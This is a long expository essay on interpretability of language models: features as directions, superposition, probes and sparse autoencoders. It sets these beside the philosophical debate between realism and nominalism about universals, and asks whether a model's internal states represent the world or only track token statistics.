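# Realism and nominalism about the internal representations of language models: what interpretability findings can show

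## Language models, their internal features and the three questions about realism

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained model between its input and its output. Researchers report that language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain internal states that stand for things like a bridge, a language or an emotion. They call these states features. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether two red things share a single item, redness. Realists about universals hold that they do, while nominalists hold that there are only the two things, or only those things and the word "red". The same disagreement can arise when a researcher says that two prompts activate the same feature. Whether the feature is a distinct working part of the model and whether it is about anything are separate questions, but they are easily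 confused with this one.

### From text to next-token probabilities

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every item that could come next. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The model then replaces each token with a list of numbers, called its embedding, and adds information about the token's position. The embedding does not depend on the surrounding words. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare it to a context-free definition, which is enough to guess that "pie" often follows "apple" but little more.

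The list of numbers next passes through a series of layers. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the list at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the list, so the list after any layer equals the embedding plus everything the layers up to that point have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). For example, the embedding of "bank" is the same in every text, but if "water", "mud" and "fish" appear earlier in the sentence, attention can add information that shifts the list towards the meaning "riverbank" and away from "lender".

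After the last layer, the model converts the final list into one score for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. With only two candidate tokens, scores of 2 and 0 would become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

The running list at one layer for one token position is called an activation. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every activation and every weight in a network. Weights are the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed when the model is in use. Researchers cannot record features directly, so they infer them from the recorded numbers.

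### Features as directions

In the simplest arrangement, each number in the list, or neuron, would stand for one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the convenient case, with one neuron for red and another for a left-facing curve. Many real neurons do not fit this pattern. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a single neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and have mostly turned from single neurons to directions, which combine many neurons in fixed proportions.

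Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (2, 1), and the proposed feature is the direction d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The feature's strength in h is found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results, which gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. The activation (0, 2.5) gives 0 × 0.6 + 2.5 × 0.8, which is also 2.0, so two activations can differ in every entry and still have the same strength along d. Researchers can also push an activation along the direction, a technique called steering. Adding three times d to h gives (3.8, 3.4), which raises the strength from 2.0 to 5.0.

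The strength measures different things for different features. Beckmann and Queloz note that for a property that comes in degrees, such as loudness, it may track how much of the property the text describes. For the Golden Gate Bridge, the strength is better understood as how relevant the input makes the bridge to predicting the next token, because a text cannot involve the bridge to degree 2.0.

The general claim behind this practice is the linear representation hypothesis. In the version set out in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), each concept has its own vector (a list of numbers, like d), and an activation is the sum of the vectors for the concepts it encodes. Researchers can test for such structure by reading a property off along a direction, or by shifting the activation along that direction and seeing what changes. *Why Linear Interpretability Works*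 (2026) calls the first method measurement and the second intervention. Barez and colleagues find support for a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some concepts have directions, and substantial evidence against a strong form, in which all do. Some features seem to need several dimensions or curved shapes. Barez and colleagues also cite an argument that features may not always exist as explicit objects in the activations and may instead emerge from the model's wider computation. The failure of the strong form would therefore count against treating every feature as a single direction, but it would not show that models lack features.

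A list of N numbers can have only N directions at right angles to one another, and a model that predicts text on every subject seems to need far more distinctions than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models fit in the extra features by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. This causes interference, since activity along one direction also registers weakly along others.

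An example with three features in two dimensions shows how this works. The features' directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so an activation of strength 1 along the first has strength −0.5 along each of the others. If the next step of the network sets negative numbers to zero, a common operation, the readings become 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. But when the first two features occur together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1 before that step, so each of the two comes out at half its true strength. The scheme therefore works well only if features rarely coincide. Elhage and colleagues found this pattern in small networks that had to compress five input features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. The networks kept only the two most important features when features were often present, but stored more than two, with some interference, when features were rare.

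Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. It would produce polysemantic neurons, but Barez and colleagues cite work showing that these can also appear in networks with enough neurons for every feature.

### How researchers look for features

One method, probing, tests for a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. To probe for sentiment, researchers collect activations from sentences labelled positive or negative and fit a direction that separates the two groups. If the probe then sorts new sentences correctly, the property is recoverable from the activations, but later layers may never use that information. The probe may also be detecting something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech, and a flexible enough probe can find patterns in noise. Barez and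 colleagues describe Hewitt and Liang's check for this last problem, which is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the original probe. A probe with 95 per cent accuracy on real labels and 90 per cent on random ones would be poor evidence that the model encodes the property.

The other main method needs no list of properties in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary of directions. From an activation h it computes a list of strengths z, most of them zero, and then adds up the dictionary directions in those strengths to get a reconstruction ĥ. Training adjusts the SAE to make the following quantity small on average over a large body of text:

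‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction. The second penalizes the total strength used, and researchers choose its weight, λ. They usually also fix the length of every dictionary direction at 1. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, the SAE could lower the penalty without making the description any sparser, by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

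To see the trade-off in the two-number example, suppose the dictionary contains d = (0.6, 0.8) and e = (0.8, −0.6). Then h = (2, 1) is exactly 2.0 of d plus 1.0 of e. The loss is the squared error plus λ times the sum of the strengths. With λ at 0.1, this description has a loss of 0.3, while using 2.0 of d alone leaves a squared error of 1.0 and has a loss of 1.2. With λ at 2, the losses are 6 and 5, so the one-item description is preferred. The activation is the same in both cases, so the number of items it seems to contain depends partly on a setting the researcher picked. It also depends on the dictionary, since an item pointing straight along h could rebuild it alone, at a strength of about 2.24. The only possible reason to exclude such an item is that the same dictionary must also describe millions of other activations. Experiments are needed to determine whether separate training runs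 settle on the same dictionary.

An item in an SAE's dictionary is called a latent. Researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it most. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a reissue of a 2024 study of the model Claude 3 Sonnet, compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons. A second model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote an explanation of each, then used that explanation to predict activations on unseen text. On average, the latents were significantly more interpretable. This is good evidence that SAEs find units that are easier to describe than neurons, but much weaker evidence that those units belong to the original model. The SAE is a different network and, as Barez and colleagues warn, can contain features that the original lacks.

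### What the word "feature" refers to

Researchers disagree about what a feature is. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) list four kinds of object that are called features, and "the same feature" means something different for each.

| Object | Example | When two prompts share it |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | The first number in h | That number is high for both |
| Direction | d = (0.6, 0.8) | Both activations have a high strength along d |
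| Dictionary item | One latent of one SAE | The SAE gives that latent a strength above zero for both |
| Circuit node | One unit in a map of which parts of the model affect which | The unit helps to produce both outputs |

Definitions also differ in what they require. Joshi and colleagues count any subspace of the representation space as a feature (any line, plane or higher-dimensional counterpart through the origin), whether or not it means anything. For Barez and colleagues, a structure is a feature only if its activity predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects the concept's expression. Bereska and Gavves define features as units that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, and mention an alternative definition on which features are the neurons of a larger, hypothetical network that the real one compresses. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026)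 uses "feature" to mean a unit of the SAE. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input and calls the direction that encodes it a "feature vector".

Whether features exist therefore depends on the definition. If any subspace counts, they exist trivially. If features are units of an SAE, they exist because somebody built the SAE, but it remains open whether anything in the language model matches them. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, it takes an experiment to determine whether features exist. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes a related shift in the history of the field. In the toy networks, the features were known directions in the input because the researchers had put them there. For SAEs on real models, researchers assume that dictionary directions correspond to basic units, usually with an ad hoc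 justification. It helps to call an item in an SAE's dictionary a "latent" and to keep "feature" for a proposed unit of the model itself, usually a direction.

"The Golden Gate Bridge feature" can mean either a direction inside a model or the bridge that the direction supposedly stands for. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two using standard terms from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, and the content is what that state is about.

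### Three questions about one sentence

Suppose a researcher gives a model two prompts, one that names the Golden Gate Bridge and one that mentions "the colored bridge in SF", and reports that "these two prompts activate the same feature." Suppose too that the two activations are the ones from the arithmetic above, (2, 1) and (0, 2.5), both with a strength of 2.0 along d.

The vehicle question is whether d picks out a distinct state that does causal work in the model. The matching strengths are not enough to answer it. Any two activations have equal strengths along every direction at right angles to the difference between them, so a match found after the fact is weak evidence. The evidence would be stronger if d also gave high readings on new prompts about the bridge and low readings on other prompts, and stronger still if changing the strength along d changed the model's output in a specific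 way.

Even if d passes such tests, the content question of what it is about remains open. The direction might stand for the bridge, for famous landmarks in general, or for nothing beyond the text. On the token-statistics reading, a model's internal states track only which tokens tend to occur together, and both prompts contain words that often occur with "San Francisco". A state can have large causal effects and still be open to that reading. Theories of content disagree about what would rule it out.

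Two people who agree that d marks a working part of the model, and that it is about the bridge, can still disagree on the universals question, which is what makes two activations the same in this respect when they were computed in separate runs and have no entry in common. Philosophers call the fact to be explained attribute agreement. A realist about universals explains it by one item that both activations share. An austere nominalist holds that the two particular activations agree and that no further entity is needed. A metalinguistic nominalist takes talk of a shared feature to be about words and how people use them.

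### Two debates called realism

The word "realism" belongs to two separate debates. Interpretability researchers who use it usually have in mind only the one from the philosophy of science, which concerns entities that nobody observes directly. If a successful theory describes electrons, scientific realists believe that electrons exist. Under Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, people who accept a theory need only believe that it gets the observable facts right. Joshi and colleagues apply this contrast to SAEs. A constructive empiricist can use latents to predict and control a model without holding that they are the model's real concepts. In their terms, an explanation has ontological faithfulness if it describes what is really there, and instrumental adequacy if it merely serves its purpose. They argue that interpretability researchers often implicitly claim ontological faithfulness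 while demonstrating only instrumental adequacy.

Some positions fall in between. Joshi and colleagues lean towards a structural view, on which experiments can reveal stable relations within a model but cannot single out one true set of underlying items. Williams and colleagues question whether a network has a single correct decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without treating any one level as the real one, and the best way to divide up a model may likewise depend on what a researcher wants to explain.

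Both sides of the debate about universals can see the two red things and read the two lists of numbers, so their disagreement is not about what anyone can observe. A person can therefore be a realist in one debate and a nominalist in the other. Someone might hold that features are as real as genes, with effects that experiments can measure, but also that nothing exists in the model except particular activations in particular runs. Someone else might believe in redness as a universal but regard every SAE latent as a convenient fiction.

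The word "platonic" makes the two debates easier to confuse. Plato's theory of forms is the classic statement of realism about universals, but Joshi and colleagues call a learned representation "platonic" when it recovers the one true set of factors behind the data. Their claim is about which factors there are, so a nominalist about universals could accept it and describe two activations that agree in one of those factors the same way they describe two red things.

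## Realism, austere nominalism and metalinguistic nominalism, applied to features

The problem of universals is the question of what, if anything, explains why different things are alike. In Plato's *Parmenides*, things become beautiful or just by partaking of a Form. Loux generalizes this into a schema in his textbook *Metaphysics*, which also distinguishes austere from metalinguistic nominalism. According to the schema, when several things agree in attribute, they do so because each bears the same relation, R, to a single further item, φ. Realists accept this schema, which nominalists reject.

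Realists and nominalists both have to account for three facts. The first is attribute agreement, as when a tomato and a fire engine are both red. The second is true predication. "Socrates is courageous" and "Plato is courageous" can both be true, and "courageous" contributes the same thing to each, which raises the question of what the word corresponds to in the world. The third is apparent reference to abstract things. "Courage is a virtue" is true and its subject looks like a name, which suggests that something bears the name.

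Reports about language models involve all three. Call an activation "bridge-active" if its strength along d is above 1.5. The activations (2, 1) and (0, 2.5) agree in attribute because both have a strength of 2.0 and so are bridge-active. The sentence "(2, 1) is bridge-active" is a true predication. In a sentence such as "the bridge feature is strongest in the middle layers", the subject seems to name something other than any one activation.

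### Realism and Armstrong's sparse universals

Realists divide what exists into particulars and universals. A particular car is in one place at a time, but many cars can have the same shape at once. Realists take that shape to be a universal, a single item that all the cars exemplify. This assumption explains all three facts. The tomato and the fire engine agree because both exemplify redness, "Socrates is courageous" is true because Socrates exemplifies courage, and "courage" names the universal that he exemplifies. Realists can also explain why agreement comes in degrees. A dog and a cat share the general universal *mammal*, while two dogs also share a more specific one.

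No consistent realist can accept a universal for every predicate. If "does not exemplify itself" expressed a universal, that universal would exemplify itself if and only if it did not, which is a contradiction. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong restricted realism much further in two volumes published in 1978. According to the summary in ontology.co's *Selected bibliography of David Malet Armstrong*, he held that universals exist only as properties of particulars or relations between them, and that predicates are no guide to which universals there are. He left that question to "total science", and so called his view a posteriori realism. On this view, universals are sparse, and most predicates have no universal of their own.

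The main objection to realism is that it explains nothing. Loux compares the realist to someone who explains sleep by a "dormitive virtue", a power that nobody can identify except as whatever causes sleep. A realist seems able to say only that circularity is what all circular things share, and that to exemplify circularity is to be circular. Armstrong's version of realism partly answers this objection. If science discovers universals, people can identify them by their place in laws and causes, and not just by the predicate they were supposed to explain. But this answer depends on the science being right, and it does not show that the laws need universals as well as the particulars they govern.

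Realism also faces a regress objection. If two activations agree because each exemplifies a universal F, then the pairs (first activation, F) and (second activation, F) also agree, because in each pair one member exemplifies the other. By the same reasoning, that agreement requires a further universal, and so on without end. Realists reply that exemplification is a "tie" rather than a relation like *being next to*, and that a tie joins a particular to a universal without needing anything else to join it to them. Loux thinks realists answer most versions of the regress convincingly, but he allows that nominalists may find the distinction between ties and relations artificial.

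### Austere nominalism: Quine's refusal to name redness

Austere nominalists hold that only concrete particulars exist and that their agreement has no deeper explanation. Quine gave the classic statement of this view in *On What There Is* (1948), although he later changed his mind about abstract entities such as classes. He argues that the word "red" is true of each red house, red rose and red sunset, but need not also name something they have in common, redness. That they are all red may be "ultimate and irreducible". Every theory has to stop explaining somewhere, and the austere nominalist stops at the fact that these things are red, one step before the realist, who treats the fact that they exemplify redness as basic.

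Austere nominalists treat predication the same way. They say that "Socrates is courageous" is true because Socrates is courageous. Loux reports that they admit this is trivial and consider that a merit, since nothing else about the world would better explain why the sentence is true.

Quine held that a theory is committed to the existence of whatever words such as "something" must range over for the theory to be true. "Some dogs are white" requires white dogs but not whiteness. "Some zoological species are cross-fertile" seems to require species, which are abstract, and anyone who asserts it remains committed to them until somebody finds a paraphrase that avoids them.

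Armstrong called this position "ostrich nominalism" because he thought Quine was ignoring a real problem. *Ostrich Nominalism* (Devitt, 2022) recounts that Armstrong wanted to know what makes many particulars all of the same type, and that Quine offers no answer. Devitt had already replied in *"Ostrich Nominalism" or "Mirage Realism"?* (1980) that the problem is not real, so the realist who posits universals to solve it is chasing a mirage. The two sides disagree about whether, once someone has explained the chemistry of a tomato's skin and a fire engine's paint, it still makes sense to ask why both are red.

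A more damaging objection is that the austere nominalist has to translate sentences about abstract things into sentences about concrete particulars, which Loux shows quickly becomes difficult. "Triangularity is a shape" can become "Triangular objects are shaped objects". But "Courage is a virtue" cannot become "Courageous people are virtuous", because a brave person may be cruel. Adding "other things being equal" helps, but the natural reading of "other things" is "their other character traits", which are abstract again. The nominalist can reply that the phrase needs no further analysis, and can likewise translate "the tomato and the fire engine have the same colour" as "they agree colourwise" without analysing "colourwise". Some austere nominalists are also prepared to give up any ordinary belief that they cannot translate.

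Austere nominalism leaves a long list of expressions unexplained and needs a separate treatment for nearly every sentence. Loux concludes that austere nominalism has a simpler ontology and realism gives simpler explanations, and that it is not obvious which kind of simplicity matters more. *A Quinean Critique of Ostrich Nominalism* (2012) disputes the claim about ontology, arguing that by Quine's own test the ostrich nominalist is committed to far more entities than the realist.

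### Metalinguistic nominalism: from Carnap to Sellars

Metalinguistic nominalists agree that only concrete particulars exist, but they take sentences about abstract things to be disguised claims about language. The idea goes back to Roscelin of Compiègne in the twelfth century. In *The Logical Syntax of Language*, Rudolf Carnap suggested carrying it out uniformly by replacing the abstract noun with the matching general term and classifying that word. "Courage is a property" becomes "'Courageous' is an adjective", and "Courage is a virtue" becomes "'Courageous' is a virtue predicate". The brave but cruel person is no longer a counterexample, because the new sentence is about a word.

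Loux raises two problems for Carnap's proposal. People have used the word "courageous" millions of times, and if the translation is about the one word they all used, it only replaces one repeatable item with another. The translation also ties each sentence to a language. English speakers who say that red is a colour would be talking about an English word, and Spanish speakers who say "Rojo es un color" would be talking about a Spanish one, yet each sentence translates the other. Brandom (2014), in *Sellars's Metalinguistic Expressivist Nominalism*, points to a related problem. Triangularity would presumably have been a property even if English had never developed, but "'Triangular' is a predicate" would not have been true.

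The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars tried to repair both faults. He compared "the word 'courageous'" to "the lion" in "The lion is tawny". No universal is tawny, so that sentence must be a general claim about individual lions, and Sellars held that talk of "the word" is likewise a general claim about individual utterances and inscriptions. To make the translations independent of any one language, he introduced dot quotation. Putting dots around "red" makes a common noun, ·red·, which applies to any expression that plays the role in its own language that "red" plays in English. Two expressions play the same role if speakers use them in the same way when they respond to what they perceive, draw inferences and guide their actions. The Spanish "rojo" and the German "rot" are therefore both ·red·s. "Red is a colour" becomes "·Red·s are colour predicates", and its Spanish equivalent becomes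 a claim about the same expressions.

Critics object that Sellars's account reintroduces universals as roles. If "rojo" and "rot" are both ·red·s because they play the same role, then that role looks like something many words share. Sellars replied that talk of roles abbreviates complicated facts about linguistic rules, which are ultimately facts about individual people who speak and write. His critics doubt that anyone can explain what a rule is without mentioning norms and standards, which also look abstract. Brandom defends part of Sellars's account, because ·red· works like "dog", which sorts things without naming an abstract doghood. But he thinks Sellars drew too strong a conclusion from this. Someone who calls triangularity a property may well be classifying expressions, but it does not follow that they are saying something about expressions. He thinks the analysis is compatible with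 nominalism but gives no argument for it.

### Tropes as a middle position

Trope theorists accept that colours and shapes exist but deny that two objects ever share one. The tomato and the fire engine each have their own redness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nominalism in Metaphysics* counts this as nominalism about universals, since every trope is a particular. Loux quotes D. C. Williams, who compared two things of the same shape to two soldiers who "wear the same uniform", rather than to two children who have the same father. The uniforms are exactly alike, but there are two of them. Similarly, (2, 1) and (0, 2.5) each have their own strength along d, and the two strengths match.

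Most trope theorists then treat an abstract noun as the name of a set of matching tropes. This has an advantage over using sets of ordinary objects, which would make having a heart the same thing as having a kidney if all creatures with hearts also had kidneys, and vice versa. Two directions in a model could likewise be active on exactly the same activations. They would count as one feature if a feature were the set of activations on which it is active, but the strengths along the two directions are different tropes and so form different sets. However, a set could not have had different members. If the bridge feature is the set of all matching strengths that ever occur, one more prompt about the bridge would have meant a different feature, which is hard to believe.

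### "The same feature" in each vocabulary

None of these philosophers was writing about language models, so stating a finding about features in their terms requires extending their theories. The table does this for the sentence "These two prompts activate the same feature."

| Position | Restatement |
|---|---|
| Realism | There is a universal, being bridge-active, and both activations exemplify it |
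| Austere nominalism | Multiplying each of the two activations by the stored vector d gives more than 1.5 |
| Metalinguistic nominalism | "Bridge-active", or any expression with the same role, applies to both activations |
| Trope theory | Each activation has its own strength along d, and the two strengths are alike in being above 1.5 |

The realist restatement is too easy to satisfy if every predicate has a universal. The activations (2, 1) and (0, 2.5) both have strengths above 1.5 along every direction between about 37 and 74 degrees from the first axis. The direction d, at about 53 degrees, is one of infinitely many in that range, so such a realist would have to say that the two prompts share infinitely many features. A follower of Armstrong can avoid this, but then needs a reason to pick out d. The threshold is also a problem, because neither activation would count as bridge-active at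 2.1, and it is hard to believe that a universal comes or goes with a number that a researcher chose. The realist would do better to point to the exact strength of 2.0 that both activations have along d, or to a threshold that the model itself uses. If a later layer responded only to strengths above 1.5, for example, the cut-off would be a fact about how the network works.

The austere restatement seems to need only two activations and one vector, d, but there can be more than one copy of d. If d comes from a sparse autoencoder, it exists as numbers in a file that people can copy. Two researchers using separate copies rely on two stored vectors that agree, and the vector was supposed to help describe this kind of agreement. An austere nominalist can say that the agreement between copies is also basic, but the single vector still does not serve as a universal. It is also not always available,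 because a language model does not keep a list of its own features, and d may not have been written down anywhere before researchers computed it.

One could instead say that d is a mathematical object, which exists once however many files record it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes nominalism about universals from nominalism about abstract entities. A philosopher who rejects only universals can accept d as an abstract particular, like the number seven, but an austere nominalist, who believes only in concrete things, cannot.

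The metalinguistic restatement fails if it means that somebody has given both activations the label "Golden Gate Bridge". Two prompts can activate the same unlabelled latent, and a wrong label does not change which prompts activate it. Brandom similarly points out that triangularity does not depend on English. Sellars's approach does better because it covers any expression with the same role, including those in languages nobody has yet spoken. If two laboratories both multiply by d and check for results above 1.5, their expressions have the same role, even if one writes its labels in Japanese. Sharing an English label does not give their expressions the same role if they use it for different directions.

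Metalinguistic nominalism therefore does not imply that researchers create features by naming them. Metalinguistic and austere nominalists agree that whether "bridge-active" applies to an activation depends on the numbers in the activation. People who say that features are "only labels" usually mean that no distinct state of the model corresponds to the label. That is an answer to the vehicle question, and experiments can refute it.

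### Whether an experiment could favour one of them

All the restatements are true exactly when both strengths along d are above 1.5. The same holds for more elaborate findings. Suppose researchers add three times d to an activation and the model begins to write about the bridge. The realist says that the activation came to exemplify a different universal. The austere nominalist says that the new activation differs from the old one, and that activations like the new one lead to text about the bridge. The metalinguistic nominalist says that different expressions apply to the two activations. None of the three had a reason to predict a different output.

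Bayes' rule shows what follows from this. For any result E,

posterior odds of realism = prior odds × P(E | realism) / P(E | nominalism)

If each possible result is as probable under realism as under nominalism, the ratio of the two probabilities is always 1. Someone who thought nominalism three times as likely as realism before the experiment should still think so afterwards, whatever the result.

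Armstrong's a posteriori realism is no exception. He left it to science to find the universals, but he thought science decides only which universals exist. If the direction d turned out to have no consistent effects, he could deny that bridge-activity is a universal and remain a realist.

The success of interpretability could also count in favour of realism as a whole. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adapts the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that a theory's success would be a miracle if the entities it describes were not real. It does so because there may be no direct test of whether a feature is real or is about anything in the world. Even if the argument works, it supports only realism about features as working parts of the model, which a nominalist about universals can accept. For example, one of the austere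 nominalists Loux describes is a scientific realist who believes only in the individual quarks, gluons and muons of physics.

Evidence arguably still matters, because it can change the difficulties each theory faces. One argument for this starts from Quine's test of commitment, which says that people should believe in whatever the best science has to mention. If this test is right, findings about features count against nominalism when nobody can restate them without mentioning features. "This layer has more features than dimensions" is a plausible example. An austere nominalist cannot restate it as a count of stored vectors, because the model stores no list of them, or as a count of activations, because a model can produce any number of these. "Some features have no label in any language" is awkward for the metalinguistic nominalist, who would have to appeal to expressions in merely possible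 languages, as Brandom does on Sellars's behalf.

This argument does not establish that universals exist. The claim that a layer has more features than dimensions can perhaps be restated as the claim that it has more directions with separate effects than dimensions. The restated claim commits us to directions, which are mathematical objects, but not to anything that activations exemplify. So if superposition is real, it may be a problem only for nominalists who reject everything abstract, not for those who reject only universals.

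Another version of the case uses a distinction from David Lewis's 1983 paper *New Work for a Theory of Universals*. In an undemanding sense of "property", the things in any collection, however arbitrary, share a property. Natural properties are the small minority that make things really alike and give them their causal powers. We can call an activation "odd-active" if researchers have already recorded it and its strength along d is above 1.5, or if they have not yet recorded it and its strength along e = (0.8, −0.6) is above 1.5. Every bridge-active activation on record is also odd-active, so the records fit both predicates equally well. If new prompts about the bridge keep giving high strengths along d and low strengths along e, then being bridge-active is the better guide to the model, and there is more reason to count it as natural.

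Experiments can thus give people a reason to draw Lewis's distinction between natural and arbitrary predicates within a model, and each theory must then account for it. A follower of Armstrong says that a universal corresponds to the natural predicate and none to the arbitrary one. A nominalist who treats all predicates alike cannot draw the distinction, so the evidence counts against that view. But Lewis pointed out that a philosopher can also take naturalness as basic and do without universals. The nominalist then accepts another unexplained notion in order to avoid positing an extra kind of entity.

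There is no agreed way to decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile. Quine warned that simplicity is not a clear and unambiguous idea, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) says it is an open question how to measure the simplicity of explanations in interpretability. The same paper compares cataloguing a model's features to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved or interact, and suggests that general laws would unify the field. Such laws would help Armstrong's side most, because he wanted science to identify universals, and a catalogue without laws leaves those universals close to dormitive virtues. A nominalist could still accept the laws as generalizations about particular activations.

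### Carnap's view that the choice is practical

Carnap came to think that philosophers had misunderstood the question of whether properties are real. In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950; reprinted in Benacerraf and Putnam's *Philosophy of mathematics*, 1983), he distinguished questions asked within a linguistic framework, meaning a way of speaking together with rules for its use, from questions about the framework as a whole. Once people have adopted a framework for properties, "These two pieces of paper have at least one color in common" is an ordinary empirical claim that they can check by looking. Carnap held that the question of whether properties are real has no factual answer when it is asked from outside the framework. It can then only be a badly worded way of asking whether to adopt the framework, which depends on how useful it would be.

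On this view, "These two prompts activate the same feature" is an empirical claim once researchers have fixed the direction and the threshold, and making it doesn't commit anyone to Platonism. Which framework to adopt is a practical question. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) observes that the various objects called features are all internal units on which researchers can intervene. Carnap would presumably have told researchers to use whichever of these objects best served their purposes, and not to ask which of them really exist.

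Carnap's view directly conflicts with the no-miracles argument. He denied that the efficiency of talk about physical things is evidence that they are real, because efficiency shows only that it is advisable to talk that way. Quine disagreed with Carnap because he saw no sharp line between choosing a language and accepting a theory. He thought people adopt an ontology much as they adopt a system of physics, by looking for the simplest scheme that fits their experience. On Quine's view, the advantages and drawbacks of realism and nominalism are weak, indirect evidence about which is true, while on Carnap's they are reasons for choosing a notation. On either view, no single experiment on a language model could settle the matter.

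### Why nominalism and the token-statistics reading are independent

Metalinguistic nominalism is about the words researchers use to describe a model, such as "feature", whereas the token-statistics reading is about the words in the text the model processes. The two are easy to confuse because both sound sceptical and both mention words. Williams and colleagues describe the issue behind the token-statistics reading as whether language models represent causal information about real things or only syntactic and distributional properties of words.

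A nominalist can reject the token-statistics reading. The Golden Gate Bridge and an activation in one run of a model are both concrete particulars, so the nominalist has no special reason to deny that the activation is about the bridge. Contents such as redness or courage are harder to explain, because the nominalist cannot say that an activation stands for a universal. But this is the familiar problem of what the word "red" means, and the nominalist can again give Quine's answer that the activation may apply to each red thing without standing for anything further.

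A realist about universals can also accept the token-statistics reading, for example by holding that the two activations exemplify the same universal, namely the property of following words that often occur near "San Francisco". The reading may even be somewhat harder for a nominalist to state, because saying that "bridge" and "San Francisco" often occur together involves counting occurrences of the same words across millions of documents. A nominalist would have to explain what makes two inscriptions the same word, which is the problem that Carnap left for Sellars.

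## When an internal state represents something, and when it only tracks token statistics

Someone who says that a language model "only learns which words go together" may be making any of three claims. The table lists them from least to most ambitious.

| Name | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training claim | Language models learn only from the statistics of text | A source of training feedback other than text |
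| Co-occurrence claim | Their internal states encode only which tokens tend to appear together | A state that encodes structure which such counts leave out |
| Text-only claim | Their internal states are never about anything outside text | A state that satisfies a good theory of content for something outside text |

The co-occurrence claim is the strict form of the token-statistics reading. People often infer it from the training claim, and then infer the text-only claim. The training claim is roughly true of pretraining, the stage in which an algorithm adjusts a model's weights to make the actual next token in each text more probable. It is less true of most chatbots, because developers train them further on people's ratings of their answers. Many current models also take in images.

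A model that encoded grammatical structure and nothing else would refute the co-occurrence claim but not the text-only claim. The text-only claim could also be false while the co-occurrence claim is true. Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that cats cause people to write about cats, and that this text causes activations in a model. If such a causal chain is enough for content, a state could encode nothing except co-occurrence and still be about cats.

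### What co-occurrence statistics contain

A common measure of how strongly two words go together is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which also figures in one theory of why different models come to resemble one another. It compares how often the words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

Suppose that "bridge" appears in 1 per cent of the passages in a collection and "Francisco" in 2 per cent, so p(a) = 0.01 and p(b) = 0.02. If the words were unrelated, both would appear in 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 of the passages. If both appear in 0.001 of them, the ratio of the actual to the expected frequency is 5, and the PMI is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. A PMI of zero means that the words appear together as often as they would if they were unrelated.

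PMI concerns one pair of outcomes, here the presence of both words. Its average over all four combinations of presence and absence, weighted by how often each occurs, is the mutual information of the two words. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses mutual information to define what it is for one thing to carry information about another:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X), the entropy of X, is the average surprise of learning X, and H(X | Y) is the average surprise left for someone who knows Y. In the example, the entropy of "bridge" is about 0.081 bits and the mutual information is about 0.0012 bits. Knowing whether a passage contains "Francisco" therefore removes only about 1.5 per cent of the uncertainty about "bridge", even though the words appear together five times as often as they would by chance. Nine in ten of the passages with "bridge" do not contain "Francisco".

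A language model has to learn much more than how often pairs of tokens occur together. After "The keys to the cabinet", the grammatical continuation is "are", although the singular noun "cabinet" on its own would make "is" more likely. The probability of a token given all the text before it can depend on anything that shapes text, including grammar, the state of a board game and the locations of cities.

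"Token statistics" can therefore mean either counts of which tokens appear near each other or this much larger set of conditional probabilities. If it means the counts, experiments can test the claim that an internal state only tracks token statistics, and in some models the claim is false. If it means the conditional probabilities, the claim is hard to refute, but it is no longer a reason to doubt that the model represents the world, because the model might track the probabilities by doing so.

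### Why training on text does not settle what a model encodes

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, call the argument that models trained on strings of text cannot have learned the structure of language the "String Statistics Strawman". They trace it to Noam Chomsky's example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" (1957), a grammatical sentence whose words rarely occur together. Simple models of word sequences could not distinguish such a sentence from an ungrammatical one. Futrell and Mahowald accept this result but deny that it applies to modern models. People learn to speak from sounds, but it does not follow that they can represent only sounds. Producing probabilities does not rule out richer structure either, since some grammars build sentences as trees and assign them probabilities.

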